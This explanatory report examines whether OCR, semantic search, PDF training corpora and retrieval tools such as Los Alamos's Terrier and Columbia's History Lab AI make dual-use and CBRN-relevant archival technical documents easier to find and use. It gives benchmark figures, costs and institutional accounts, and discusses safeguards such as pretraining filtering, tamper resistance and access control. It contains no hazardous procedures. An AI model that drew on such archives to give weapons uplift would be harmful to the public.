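# Digitized Technical Archives and Dual-Use Risk from AI

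## Old technical records and how their text reaches AI models

Archival technical literature consists of older reports, patents, manuals and papers that specialists wrote for each other and that survive on paper, on film or as scanned images. Much of it concerns ordinary matters such as alloys, lenses, tyres and mine safety. Some of it is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm, and some bears on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or hazards. The public has long had the legal right to read this material, but finding the right page took time, travel and some knowledge of library filing. Software now turns images of old pages into text, search systems find passages by their meaning, and AI developers train language models on text from similar collections. The policy question is whether this makes dangerous work feasible for more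 people and, if so, what developers and archives could do about it.

### What the archives hold

Government technical reports are detailed accounts of publicly funded research, written by laboratories and contractors. According to the Center for Research Libraries, a library consortium, they range from a few pages to several hundred and can include maps, blueprints, schematics and data recordings. Many were never secret. Others are declassified, meaning that a government restricted them and later released them after a review.

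Patents are public because inventors must disclose how their inventions work in exchange for temporary exclusive rights. Manuals give procedures for running and repairing equipment. Old journals and books contain methods and results that later textbooks may have shortened or dropped.

### Public in law, hard to use

Around 2010, librarians working with the Center for Research Libraries on the Technical Report Archive & Image Library (TRAIL), a shared scanning project, explained why researchers struggled to find old reports even in libraries that owned them. Agencies had sent out reports through many channels over many years, so sets were incomplete. Readers often had to consult more than one index. Holdings mixed print with microfiche (sheets of film with shrunken page images), and some copies were falling apart. Most catalogues listed a whole series under one entry, so a library could own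 a report whose title did not appear in its catalogue.

Microfiche cost little and took up less space than paper. According to GPO, the US government's printing office, the Department of Energy was still sending libraries more than 14,000 technical reports a year on microfiche in the early 1990s.

Digitization is incomplete. *Document Availability*, a page from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), lists over 2.9 million citations but only about 445,000 full-text documents, or roughly 15 percent. Some of the rest is digitized elsewhere, because a citation may point to a journal article that a publisher hosts. But OSTI also keeps paper and microfiche reports that nobody has scanned, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a request for one may trigger a review before release.

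Even a scanned document can be hard to find if its catalogue entry contains little detail. UW–Madison Libraries warn that TRAIL's own search covers titles, authors and report numbers, but not the reports' text. The US patent office had a similar limit for years. In a notice archived in 2012, it told users that they could search patents from 1790 through 1975 only by number, issue date and classification, and the Max Planck Digital Library gives its researchers the same warning. An engineer looking for a 1950s patent for a particular valve had to know its number or date, or look through a whole class of page images.

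Declassified records were also hard to search. *History Lab AI*, a presentation by historians at Columbia University's History Lab who collect such records, describes millions of scanned images with no searchable text, spread across separate government sites with different formats and minimal descriptions.

Practical obscurity is the legal term for the protection that public information gets from being hard to find, read or combine. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court case, whose text FindLaw reproduces. Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's criminal record, arguing that arrests and convictions are public events. The Court ruled against them. It saw a "vast difference" between what a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It also recognized that a compilation can affect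 privacy more than its separate pieces do. This is known as aggregation, or the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information become more sensitive when combined.

The case was about personal privacy and does not give a government the right to keep a released engineering report obscure. Its underlying factual claim still applies, however, and there is recent evidence that AI weakens this kind of protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified pseudonymous users of an online forum from their profiles and conversations with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. They concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects such users. Forum posts, though, are clean digital text from the start, so the agent did not have to read faded carbon copies, and identifying a user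 takes no laboratory skill.

### From the shelf to searchable text

An invented but typical example is an eighty-page report from 1954 in which a government laboratory measured how copper alloys corrode in seawater. It is a typescript with tables of weight loss, a few equations and photographs of pitted samples. One university has a bound copy and another has the microfiche.

Someone first has to scan the corrosion report. TRAIL has scanned many report series since its founding in 2006 and has deposited the files with partner universities. A person can now read the report on a screen, but the file is only an image, with no machine-readable text.

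The next step is optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into searchable text. A newer alternative is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can transcribe a page or answer questions about it directly. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes how the company built a large text collection from PDF files, compares the available methods. The company's engineers judged vision-language models best at following a page's reading order and at handling tables and mathematics. They also found that these models sometimes output names, tables or entire pages that are not in the original, and that these errors are hard to detect. In the corrosion report, a wrong digit in a column of weight losses would look as plausible as the right one. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists old scans, dense tables and mathematics among the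 things that document-reading models still get wrong.

The next step is to build an index. A keyword index records which words occur on which pages. A semantic index stores each passage as a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "marine corrosion" can then find a page that mentions only "attack by salt water".

Indexing has become very cheap. *GovScape* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) made 10 million PDFs from US government websites, about 71 million pages, searchable by keyword, meaning and appearance for roughly $1,500 in computing and $1,000 in storage fees. To keep the work efficient, the team dropped every file longer than 50 pages. It also skipped pages with no embedded text, including scans that nobody had put through OCR. Either rule would have excluded the corrosion report. The costs don't include scanning or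 OCR.

### The training route

The text can then reach a language model in two ways. One is through a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model first learns.

Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. PDFs make up only about 0.6 percent of its files, but Hugging Face collected them because they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports, government papers and manuals. Common Crawl had cut off every file above a size limit, so Hugging Face's engineers tried to download 303 million incomplete files again from their original sites. They got 162 million, of which 137 million were usable PDFs. They combined these with the files that were already complete, then removed corrupt files and exact copies, which left 1.29 billion. A small classifier then sent files with readable embedded text to lightweight extraction software and files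 that looked like scans to a vision-language model. After cleaning the text and removing near-duplicates, the engineers had about 3 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

The corrosion report could drop out at several of these points, and its file size alone might exclude it. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete originals also exist. The crawl's size limit, then about one megabyte, had truncated 23 percent of the documents, which held 63 percent of the text. Two common extraction programs recovered only 1.4 and 11.4 percent of that text from the truncated files. Common Crawl raised the limit to about five megabytes in March 2025, but by Foppiano's calculation, files holding 30 percent of the text would still exceed it. These figures count only embedded text, so a scan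 that has not been converted to text counts as zero. Scanned reports are large files, and their losses could well be worse.

Some corpora take archives in bulk instead of relying on web crawls. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two language models on it. Their sources include millions of US patents and applications going back to the eighteenth century, more than 2.7 million documents from the government's publishing office, and digitized old books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) provides the OCR text of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, and a follow-up, *Institutional Books* (2026), provides a cleaned and restructured version containing 217 billion tokens. Archival text is therefore already in training data, but coverage is uneven, partly because many old books exist only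 as PDFs, and not all of those have good OCR. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes this difficulty from the experience of building such collections.

Training on the corrosion report adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, rather than storing a copy of the report. What remains of any one document may be a fact, a slight contribution to a general pattern, or nothing usable. To reduce a model's hazardous knowledge, a developer can try pretraining data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the corpus before training begins. Further training may later restore that knowledge, especially in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore a capability that a developer removed.

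### The retrieval route

Text from old records can also reach a model through a search tool that uses retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. The Columbia University History Lab built such a tool for its collection of more than five million declassified documents. Software converts the user's plain-English question into a vector, compares it with the stored vectors of document passages, and fetches the closest matches. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs a tool on the same principle inside its classified network, as Bartman describes in *Fetching for knowledge* (2026).

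A model on this route gets the page itself, so it does not need to remember the corrosion report from training. The numbers will be intact if the OCR was good, and the user can check them against the original. Filtering the pretraining corpus therefore does not stop a model from reading a document that someone gives it later, although it may leave the model less able to understand it.

The two routes also differ in who controls the text. The developer decides once what goes into training, before anyone uses the model, whereas the archive decides what can be retrieved and can change that decision later. The History Lab's presentation describes an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, that lets outside AI assistants query a collection while the archive chooses whether they get full text or only catalogue data. The archive loses this control over files that have been downloaded in bulk,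 because anyone who has them can index them privately and pair the index with an open-weight model without the archive seeing the queries.

### What would have to be true for the risk to rise

Suppose the 1954 report had dealt with something dangerous. Whether AI makes it more dangerous now depends on several separate questions:

- Can someone who wants the text find it, without already knowing the title or report number?
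- Can a machine read the page accurately, tables and equations included?
- Can the person, or the model helping them, understand what it means and notice what is missing or wrong?
- Can they act on it, with real materials and equipment?
- Could they have got the same information elsewhere anyway, from a textbook, an ordinary web search or an older model?

A reader can understand a written procedure and still be unable to carry it out, because written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice. The corrosion report might include an instruction to polish each sample until it is free of scratches, but a novice would still ruin the first dozen. A search tool can retrieve only what people wrote down. One of the leaders of the Los Alamos search tool told Bartman that most of the people who created the laboratory's eighty years of information are no longer there.

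Model developers face the same distinction when they test for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring a language model's chemical knowledge with a public set of questions on proxy knowledge. This is harmless knowledge close to a hazardous subject, which testers use in place of the hazardous knowledge itself. The report cautions that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability.

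The last question on the list is about comparison. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a tool than with what they had before, so any claim of uplift depends on the baseline. For biological weapons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the model with open-weight models already in circulation and rates its marginal contribution as immaterial. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but every new open-weight model raises the baseline for the next, and many immaterial increases can add up to a large one. The baseline is also hard to set for old documents, because a page that has been on a public server since 2009 was hardly available if no search could reach it.

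The comparison should also include usefulness to legitimate readers. The people who wrote to thank TRAIL included the president of a volunteer coal-mining archive in Pennsylvania and an engineering professor at Cambridge who wanted a study of pneumatic tyres. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that in chemistry, a system that improves synthesis may help make both medicines and toxic substances. In cybersecurity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), helpful and harmful requests can be difficult to tell apart, so overly aggressive safeguards get in the way of defenders.

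No single study measures every step from an archived document to harm. A direct test would require giving people real hazardous documents and watching how far they got, which no responsible researcher would do. The available evidence covers the steps separately: OCR benchmarks bear on reading, archive projects on finding, filtering experiments on what a model knows, and trials with human participants on understanding and, in part, on acting. A strong result at one step does not carry over to the next. Making a document ten times easier to find could matter a great deal to a skilled group that lacked only that document, but it would change very little if nobody could act on even a perfect copy.

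## Measurements of how well machines read old documents

Classic OCR tends to leave visible errors, such as misspelled words and scrambled columns, while vision-language models usually produce clean text that may not match the page. The best vision-language models now score very highly on modern documents but much lower on old scans. The remaining errors matter more for some uses of the text than for others.

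### How classic OCR works and where it fails

A classic OCR program works through a page in stages. It cleans up the image, for example by straightening it and turning greys into black or white. It divides the page into blocks, finds the lines in each block, and passes each line to a recognizer, which outputs the most likely characters. Early recognizers cut a line into separate letters and matched their shapes, while current ones use neural networks. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), most systems still chain several nearly independent stages, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

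The program could misread the 1954 corrosion report at any of these stages. It might read an "e" as a "c" where the typewriter ribbon was faint. If it missed the gap between two columns, it would read straight across both and produce correct words in a useless order. It might keep the digits in a table but lose the link between each number and its column heading. In formulas, a character's position affects its meaning, so flattening 10³ into a plain line of characters gives 103. The program can recover only the labels from a drawing.

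In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, nearly all of it OCR text from the Internet Archive. Kocur used four simple detectors to find signs of misreading, such as a digit joined to a letter or a long word with no vowels. They flagged 1.83 percent of the words in the scanned documents and 0.26 percent in a smaller set of clean transcriptions, so Kocur took the difference, 1.57 percent, as the rate of true corruption. The detectors cannot catch a misreading that produces an ordinary-looking word.

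Kocur then tried to correct twenty short passages by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68 percent of the characters were wrong. The other nine, or 45 percent of the sample, could not be corrected because lines from two columns alternated or a fragment of a neighbouring article was mixed in. The sample is small, and one person corrected it without seeing the original pages. Most of the documents were issues of periodicals, which often have several columns, so machines may read single-column typescripts better. Still, text can have a low character error rate and be impossible to follow.

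### Why vision-language models invent text

A vision-language model converts the page image into a series of vectors and then writes the transcription one token at a time. Each token depends on both the image and the text the model has already written. The earlier text helps with faded type, because a model that has written "the rate of corr" can fill in a smudged "osion". It also leads the model to invent text, because the model still produces a likely continuation where the image gives little evidence.

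*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly vision-language models rely on expected language. The researchers scrambled some of the characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and rendered the result as clear images. The correct answer was the scrambled text exactly as shown. At the strongest scrambling, error rates rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for two classic text recognizers and by 11 to 42 points for five vision-language models. Shuffling whole words had little effect on either group. The researchers think the vision-language models were probably changing strange words into familiar ones, but note that the models may simply be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters.

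This matters for technical records because part numbers, chemical names and columns of measurements are also hard to predict from context. That study did not test them, however, and its results for scrambled Greek words may not apply to numbers in a table.

Blank pages are an extreme case because they offer no visual evidence. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The first version made up text when given a blank page because a software bug had removed blank pages from its training data. Fixing the bug left the model's overall benchmark score unchanged at 78.5, so the benchmark had not detected the problem. Hugging Face found similar invented text on about 0.1 percent of the pages it transcribed for its PDF collection. On blank pages and pages that were mostly pictures, the model it used wrote fluent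 paragraphs unrelated to the page. The engineers could remove these paragraphs only because they all began the same way.

Models can also get stuck repeating text. Gardella and colleagues often saw this at long rows of dots, which many old reports use in tables of contents. Karamolegkou and colleagues found repetition only in vision-language models. A classic recognizer's output length is much more constrained, so it does not get stuck like this.

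### Accuracy on modern pages and old scans

The most widely used public test of page reading is OmniDocBench, whose current version has 1,651 pages of ten document types. Its overall score averages the results for text, formulas and tables. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 96.58 out of 100 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists overall scores of 93 to 95 for four other small models released in the first half of 2026.

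The same four models do much worse on a harder benchmark. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares clean pages with digitally degraded and real-world ones. The models score 64 to 70 on the clean pages and 46 to 58 on the real-world ones. Different pages and scoring rules may explain much of the gap between these scores and the survey's. The drop from clean to real-world pages within this benchmark is better evidence that page condition still matters.

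Poznanski and colleagues are among the few to report results for old scans separately. Their benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, consists of pass-or-fail checks on English documents. A check might test whether a phrase appears exactly as printed, or whether a table cell is next to the right neighbour. The table shows the percentage of checks that each of four systems passed.

| Type of page or check | First olmOCR (February 2025) | Mistral OCR (March 2025) | olmOCR 2 (October 2025) | Chandra OCR (October 2025) |
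|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several columns | 67.6 | 71.3 | 83.7 | 81.2 |
| Tables | 62.3 | 60.6 | 84.9 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics in old scans | 67.5 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 80.3 |
| Other old scans | 38.6 | 29.3 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| No runaway repetition or foreign characters | 97.9 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

Between February and October 2025, olmOCR improved by about 23 points on tables but only 9 on ordinary old scans. One wrong letter can fail a whole phrase, so a score near 50 means that exact wording from an old page was still unreliable in late 2025, not that half the characters were wrong. One reason may be that fewer than 10,000 of the roughly 268,000 pages in one of olmOCR 2's training sets came from national archives.

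The test material closest to typed government reports on film comes from Uruguay. Gardella and colleagues used 175 page images from a microfilm archive of more than 3 million pages, mostly typewritten reports and other papers that government agencies produced during the 1973–1985 dictatorship. The scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise and scanning defects. The researchers compared 18 system configurations by character error rate, the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the true text.

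On the median page, the best vision-language model, the open-weight Qwen 3.6, had a character error rate of 1.72 percent, while Tesseract, a widely used traditional OCR program, had 11.86 percent. Qwen 3.6 got 5 percent of words wrong, compared with nearly 30 percent for Tesseract.

Qwen's mean error rate was 11.17 percent, slightly higher than the 10.23 percent of DocTR, a classic system. Qwen's mean was more than six times its median because it failed badly on a few pages, sometimes skipping large parts of a page or repeating text. An archive that checks its new transcriptions by sampling a few pages could easily miss such failures.

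Error rates also weight all characters equally. Gardella and colleagues found fluent substitutions, including wrong names, that changed the meaning of a sentence but barely affected the score. Qwen also corrected some misspelled words and left others alone, despite instructions to preserve the original spelling. In a technical report, the equivalent error would be a plausible but wrong material or unit.

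These results are already slightly behind the technology. The study tested only systems that run locally, because the archive is sensitive. Developers have since released newer systems. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* cites Mistral OCR 4.1 from July 2026 and LightOnOCR-3 from October 2026.

### Tables, formulas and drawings

Technical reports depend more on tables and formulas than most historical documents do. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports that the four small models score 82 to 90 on tables in clean pages, but 60 to 73 on tables in real-world pages. They score lower on formulas, with 28 to 38 on clean pages and 14 to 30 on real-world pages. By contrast, OvisOCR2's developers report the highest formula score of any system on OmniDocBench, so formula results depend heavily on the pages tested and on how the benchmark scores them.

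In olmOCR-Bench, systems score higher on old scans of mathematics than on other old scans. The two categories use different pages and different checks, so this doesn't mean that formulas are easier to read than prose. The mathematics check compares how formulas look when rendered.

There is even less evidence on drawings. The overall scores above cover text, formulas and tables, but do not measure how well a system understands diagrams. Hugging Face found that even when a PDF already contained machine-readable text, charts often yielded loose letters, axis labels and numbers unconnected to the surrounding words. If the key information in a report is the shape of a part or the arrangement of an apparatus, a perfect transcription of its words would miss it.

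None of these benchmarks tests dual-use technical text. They show that machines can read much of an old typescript, but not how often machines would correctly transcribe a particular kind of hazardous detail. That detail may be in the tables, formulas and drawings, where results vary most.

### What it costs to read a page

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) put the cost of running their first model at about $190 per million pages, compared with $12,480 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. *DharmaOCR* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, Amazon Textract and Google Vision charged $1,500 per million pages, and a Google service that uses generative AI to extract information charged $30,000.

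The speed of Hugging Face's model supports the low figure. The model read 5.17 pages per second on one H100, a high-end AI chip, so a million pages would take about 54 hours. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to roughly $160.

At these prices, reading the eighty-page corrosion report would cost about 1.5 cents with olmOCR, 12 cents with Textract and $2.40 with Google's more expensive service. A million reports of the same length would cost about $15,000 with olmOCR. These figures exclude the cost of scanning the paper or film and checking the output by hand. But a small organization or a determined individual could afford to transcribe collections that are already online as images.

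### What errors do to search and to answers

A keyword search finds a word only if the software has read every letter correctly. If a program reads each character correctly with probability *p* and errors are independent, it reads a ten-letter term such as "electrodes" correctly with probability *p*¹⁰. The table also shows the probability for a twenty-letter phrase, ignoring spaces, and the chance of finding a ten-letter term that occurs three times in a document.

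| Characters read correctly | Ten-letter term intact | Twenty-letter phrase intact | At least one of three occurrences intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 94% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Raising OCR accuracy from 95 to 99.5 percent cuts the share of missed terms from 40 to 5 percent. Repetition of a term helps even more. A search for a report's main subject will probably succeed even with mediocre OCR, because the word appears many times, but a detail mentioned only once is much easier to miss.

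Real errors cluster on bad pages and in faint lines, which leaves more words intact elsewhere than the simple model of independent errors predicts. The Uruguayan results give a rough check on that model. If errors were independent, Tesseract's median character error rate would damage about 47 percent of five-letter words, but its median word error rate was about 30 percent. For DocTR, the same calculation gives 26 percent, close to the measured 25 percent. The model is therefore a reasonable guide for some systems but overestimates word errors for others.

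Studies that test search directly also find losses. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which OCR errors caused searches to miss 7 percent of the relevant documents, and other work in which results began to worsen once 5 percent of words were wrong. Semantic search may be less affected, since it does not depend on exact spelling.

Small error rates matter more for numbers than for ordinary text. If a program reads 99.5 percent of digits correctly, a table of 200 four-digit measurements will contain about four wrong values. A search would still find the document easily, but a reader would need to check the table against the scan before relying on it.

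Piryani and colleagues tested how OCR errors affect language models' ability to answer questions about old documents in English, French and German. They gave the models passages with the original OCR errors and the same passages with corrected text. With the errors, the share of English responses containing the right answer fell by 8 to 15 percent, depending on the model. In French it fell by about 20 percent, even though the French passages had fewer wrong characters. Errors matter when they occur in the answer itself or in the words needed to find it, so an average error rate is a poor predictor of performance. The German results were far worse, but native speakers also rated the German questions and answers as poor, so those figures are hard to interpret.

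Asking a language model to correct the text first had mixed results. On 513 English questions, exact answers rose from 9.4 to 12.3 percent after correction, compared with 16.8 percent with a human-checked text. But the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 46 to 43 percent. A model that corrects text without seeing the page can restore a damaged word or replace it with a wrong one. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

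*Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 724 pages from eighteenth-century British books, scoring them separately on detecting whether a page contained Latin and on copying it out. Three text-only models worked from raw OCR and then from a version that another AI model had corrected. Their scores for copying out the Latin were 14 to 18 points lower on a 100-point scale with raw OCR than with the corrected text, while their scores for detecting it were only 1 to 3 points lower.

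Poor OCR may therefore hide the details of an archive more than its subject matter. Someone can find the right report through an index full of OCR errors, then read the scan or give the image to a model. In the Latin study, one vision-language model working only from page images scored 79.8 on extraction, while the best text-only model using raw OCR scored 72.3. Another image-only model scored 56.5, so how well extraction from images works depends on the model.

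### Text collections built from PDFs

Cheap transcription has made PDFs a major source of training text. Hugging Face's collection contains 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. Foppiano counts roughly 4.3 trillion tokens of PDF text in an open pool that combines most of that collection with text from another 137 million documents.

Developers use machine-transcribed text to train language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 972 billion tokens from 101 million academic PDFs transcribed by olmOCR. About 805 billion of those tokens went into the main training mix, making up 13.6 percent of it. These counts include recent papers as well as old ones, so they give only an upper limit on the amount of archival text.

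Old technical material can disappear while a collection is being built, even when the OCR works. Hugging Face's classifier for picking out scans scored 0.71 on a measure that combines missed scans and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It sent about 369 million files, more than a quarter of the total, to the vision-language model. Lightweight software handled the rest, and it would have found little or nothing in any scan the classifier missed.

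In Foppiano's sample of web PDFs, only 5 percent of files had more than 50 pages, but those files held 54 percent of the text. If the government PDFs behind GovScape resemble that sample, GovScape's 50-page limit alone removed about half the text.

Cleaning can also remove numbers. When Hugging Face tested ways of handling badly extracted tables, deleting every table gave the best results on its evaluation tasks. The engineers suspected this was because only two of the tasks required understanding tables, and they chose to repair or clean the broken tables instead. Kocur's pipeline dropped lines in which too few of the words were alphabetic. These were about a tenth of all lines but held 52 percent of the digits. Such a rule would delete the measurements from the corrosion report while keeping the discussion.

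### What a language model learns from damaged text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. Talkie is a "vintage" language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on English text from before 1931. The developers chose that cutoff because works published through 1930 are in the public domain in the United States. The corpus has 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. All of it came from physical pages, so transcription quality affects the entire corpus.

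To measure that effect, Levine and colleagues trained language models on conventional OCR and human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts, and averaged the results over 63 tests. They measured learning efficiency, which is a model's performance for a given amount of computing, as a percentage of the performance of a model trained on the human transcriptions. Raw OCR gave a learning efficiency of 30 percent. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules raised it to about 70 percent according to their written account, or 68 percent according to their chart.

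These percentages describe average performance on general tests for a fixed amount of computing, so a figure of 30 percent does not mean that a model learned 30 percent of the facts in the documents. Levine and colleagues give no separate figure for scientific or technical knowledge, and the result may be better or worse for a corrosion table than for a novel. The result does show that an archive's presence in a training corpus is a poor guide to how much a model has learned from it. It also shows that simple cleaning can recover more than half of the loss, so bad OCR will probably weaken quickly as a safeguard.

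Modern vision-language systems are more accurate at OCR, but Levine and colleagues found that they tended to insert modern facts into the old texts. This defeats the purpose of talkie, a model meant to contain no information from after 1930. In a technical archive, a transcription could mix the original author's findings with later knowledge, and a reader could not separate them without checking the scan. Talkie's developers are building their own OCR system for historical text.

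Talkie's developers also compared it with a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of training computation that learned from web text instead. Both models can be downloaded from the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm. Talkie did worse on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. The developers suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap, but this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

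Talkie also learned some things that its developers tried to exclude. They used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but old texts can be misdated or include introductions and footnotes added later. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War. Transcription errors made the corpus much less useful for learning overall but did not reliably prevent the models from learning particular facts.

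Levine and colleagues plan to transcribe the corpus again with their new OCR system. They estimate that they can also expand it to well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and that this alone would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

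## What institutions report after opening archives to AI search

Benchmarks test machines on individual pages. The main evidence on what happens when an institution puts AI search over a whole archive comes from the institutions' own magazine articles, slides, press releases and programme descriptions. These are reliable enough on what a system contains and how it works, because the people who run it know that directly. They are weak evidence on how much it helps, because their writers want the project to succeed and none of the reports below compares the new tool with the old way of searching. None of them measures misuse either.

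### Terrier at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, keeps its historical records in a classified library. The library's director, Ali (2021), wrote in *Titan on the Red* that the collection held tens of millions of items. Staff had digitized less than 10 percent of them and catalogued less than 10 percent of the digitized items. This left 2.4 million digitized documents that nobody could search, and cataloguing them at the existing rate would have taken more than 400 years. Ali expected a planned AI system to make them searchable within months of coming online.

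Terrier, the tool that Bartman described in January 2026, has the same purpose. It runs on the laboratory's classified network and combines documents from several repositories that researchers used to search separately. Its developers began by building a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and their relations that software can follow. For corrosion, an engineer might enter "copper alloy", "seawater" and "pitting", and record that pitting is a type of corrosion. Software would then link the 1954 corrosion report to each concept it discusses. A search for corrosion could find a report that mentions only pitting, and a reader could move from there to other reports on the same alloy.

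The Terrier team built the first version of its graph by interviewing weapons experts, then used software to attach the documents. Older OCR often misread the pages, so the software extracted wrong metadata, such as subjects and dates, and indexed the documents badly. The programme's manager told Bartman that human cataloguers would do better, but that one person would need about 2,000 years to do the job. Over the previous two years, the team had reprocessed the documents with newer OCR. Language models then wrote summaries, picked out keywords and extracted metadata that experts could review. Researchers can now search more than two million documents through a chatbot.

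The 2,000-year figure is an estimate of one person's labour, so a hundred cataloguers would need about twenty years. It explains why nobody tried to do the job by hand, but it does not measure the quality of Terrier's indexing. It compares careful human work with machine indexing whose accuracy the laboratory has not published.

Progress since 2021 has been slower than Ali's article suggested. More than four years later, Bartman reported two million searchable documents. Even if each counts as one item, that is at most about a tenth of a collection of tens of millions. Much of the rest still needs scanning. Snead reports in *Archives for the future* (2026) that the library has bought a high-speed scanner that should do the work of eight to ten ordinary ones. In a pilot, it saved 36 hours of staff time on six boxes of records.

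Terrier retrieves documents to answer questions and links to the ones it used. Ham (2026) adds in a Los Alamos slide presentation, *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, that the tool suggests further questions based on the user's searches and selected documents. Staff can replace the underlying language model without rebuilding the rest of the tool.

Ham calls security and enforcing need-to-know Terrier's "number one mission". A security clearance lets someone see information up to a certain level of secrecy, while need-to-know limits them to the information their work requires. Terrier links each document to access groups when the document enters the system. Any retrieval system with such rules must check access before the language model reads a passage, because the model's answer can reveal a page's contents to someone who cannot open it. Automatic summaries and keywords need the same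 protection. Ham's slides don't include a figure for how often a document ends up in the wrong group.

Neither Bartman nor Ham reports how often Terrier finds the right document, how much time it saves or how often its answers are wrong. Ham lists preventing hallucinations (text the model invents) among the project's challenges, along with funding and hardware. Outsiders cannot test a classified system, so these gaps will probably remain. Terrier's users are cleared specialists who can recognize a bad answer and ask a colleague about it, so even a well-measured benefit to them would not reliably predict what a novice could do with similar software.

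### History Lab AI at Columbia

Columbia's tool opens a different kind of archive to a much wider public. History Lab (2025) launched History Lab AI on September 26, 2025, with over five million declassified documents, or about 18 million pages, dating from 1941 to 2005. They include CIA records, State Department cables and presidents' daily intelligence briefings. Anyone can use the tool for free after logging in. The team said at the launch that requiring logins lets it see how people use the tool and where the tool performs poorly.

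The team combined the collections in one database and ran OCR on all of them. It then split the text into overlapping chunks of up to 512 tokens, the limit of its vector software, and converted each chunk into a vector. The overlap keeps sentences near a boundary together with their context. Because the catalogue descriptions were unreliable, the team indexed the documents' full text as well. It advises other archives that 10,000 documents with good OCR are more useful than 100 perfectly catalogued ones. Los Alamos also found that OCR quality matters, after bad OCR spoiled its index.

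Before the launch, about 300 people tried the tool over six months. They held 800 conversations and sent about 3,600 messages, so the average user came back only once or twice. The Columbia University History Lab says in its slides that questions that once took days now take minutes, and that the benefit depends on teaching people to use such tools well. The speedup is plausible for someone who would otherwise have searched several government websites, but the slides include no timed comparison.

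The chat log from the Columbia University History Lab's launch session contains some informal evidence from users. One participant found documents they hadn't known existed, and was impressed that the tool handled many variant names for the same subject. Another noticed that it returned five documents for every question. When they asked for more, the tool replied that it had only five on that topic. A historian who believed that answer might conclude that a large body of records did not exist.

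*AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, an independent critique of archive chatbots by Finn and Khosrowi, raises related problems. It discusses tools at the European Parliament's archives, Luxembourg's national library and the US National Archives. Finn and Khosrowi value such tools for finding documents that share a theme but no keywords. But a chatbot can draw only on what an archive has chosen to digitize, and users with no other information on the subject may not notice errors. Finn and Khosrowi also object to marketing that blurs finding records with interpreting them. A historian who finds a memo with a chatbot still has to work out why someone wrote it and whether it is accurate. An engineer who finds an old measurement likewise has to check whether a later report corrected it.

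### How the two systems differ

| | Terrier | History Lab AI |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Researchers with clearance and need-to-know | Anyone with internet access |
| Size of collection | More than 2 million documents | More than 5 million documents |
| Subject matter | Nuclear weapons research and production | Mostly diplomacy, intelligence and military affairs |
| Main access control | Rules for each user and document | Government review before release |
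| Availability of copies | Held on a classified network | Downloadable dataset |

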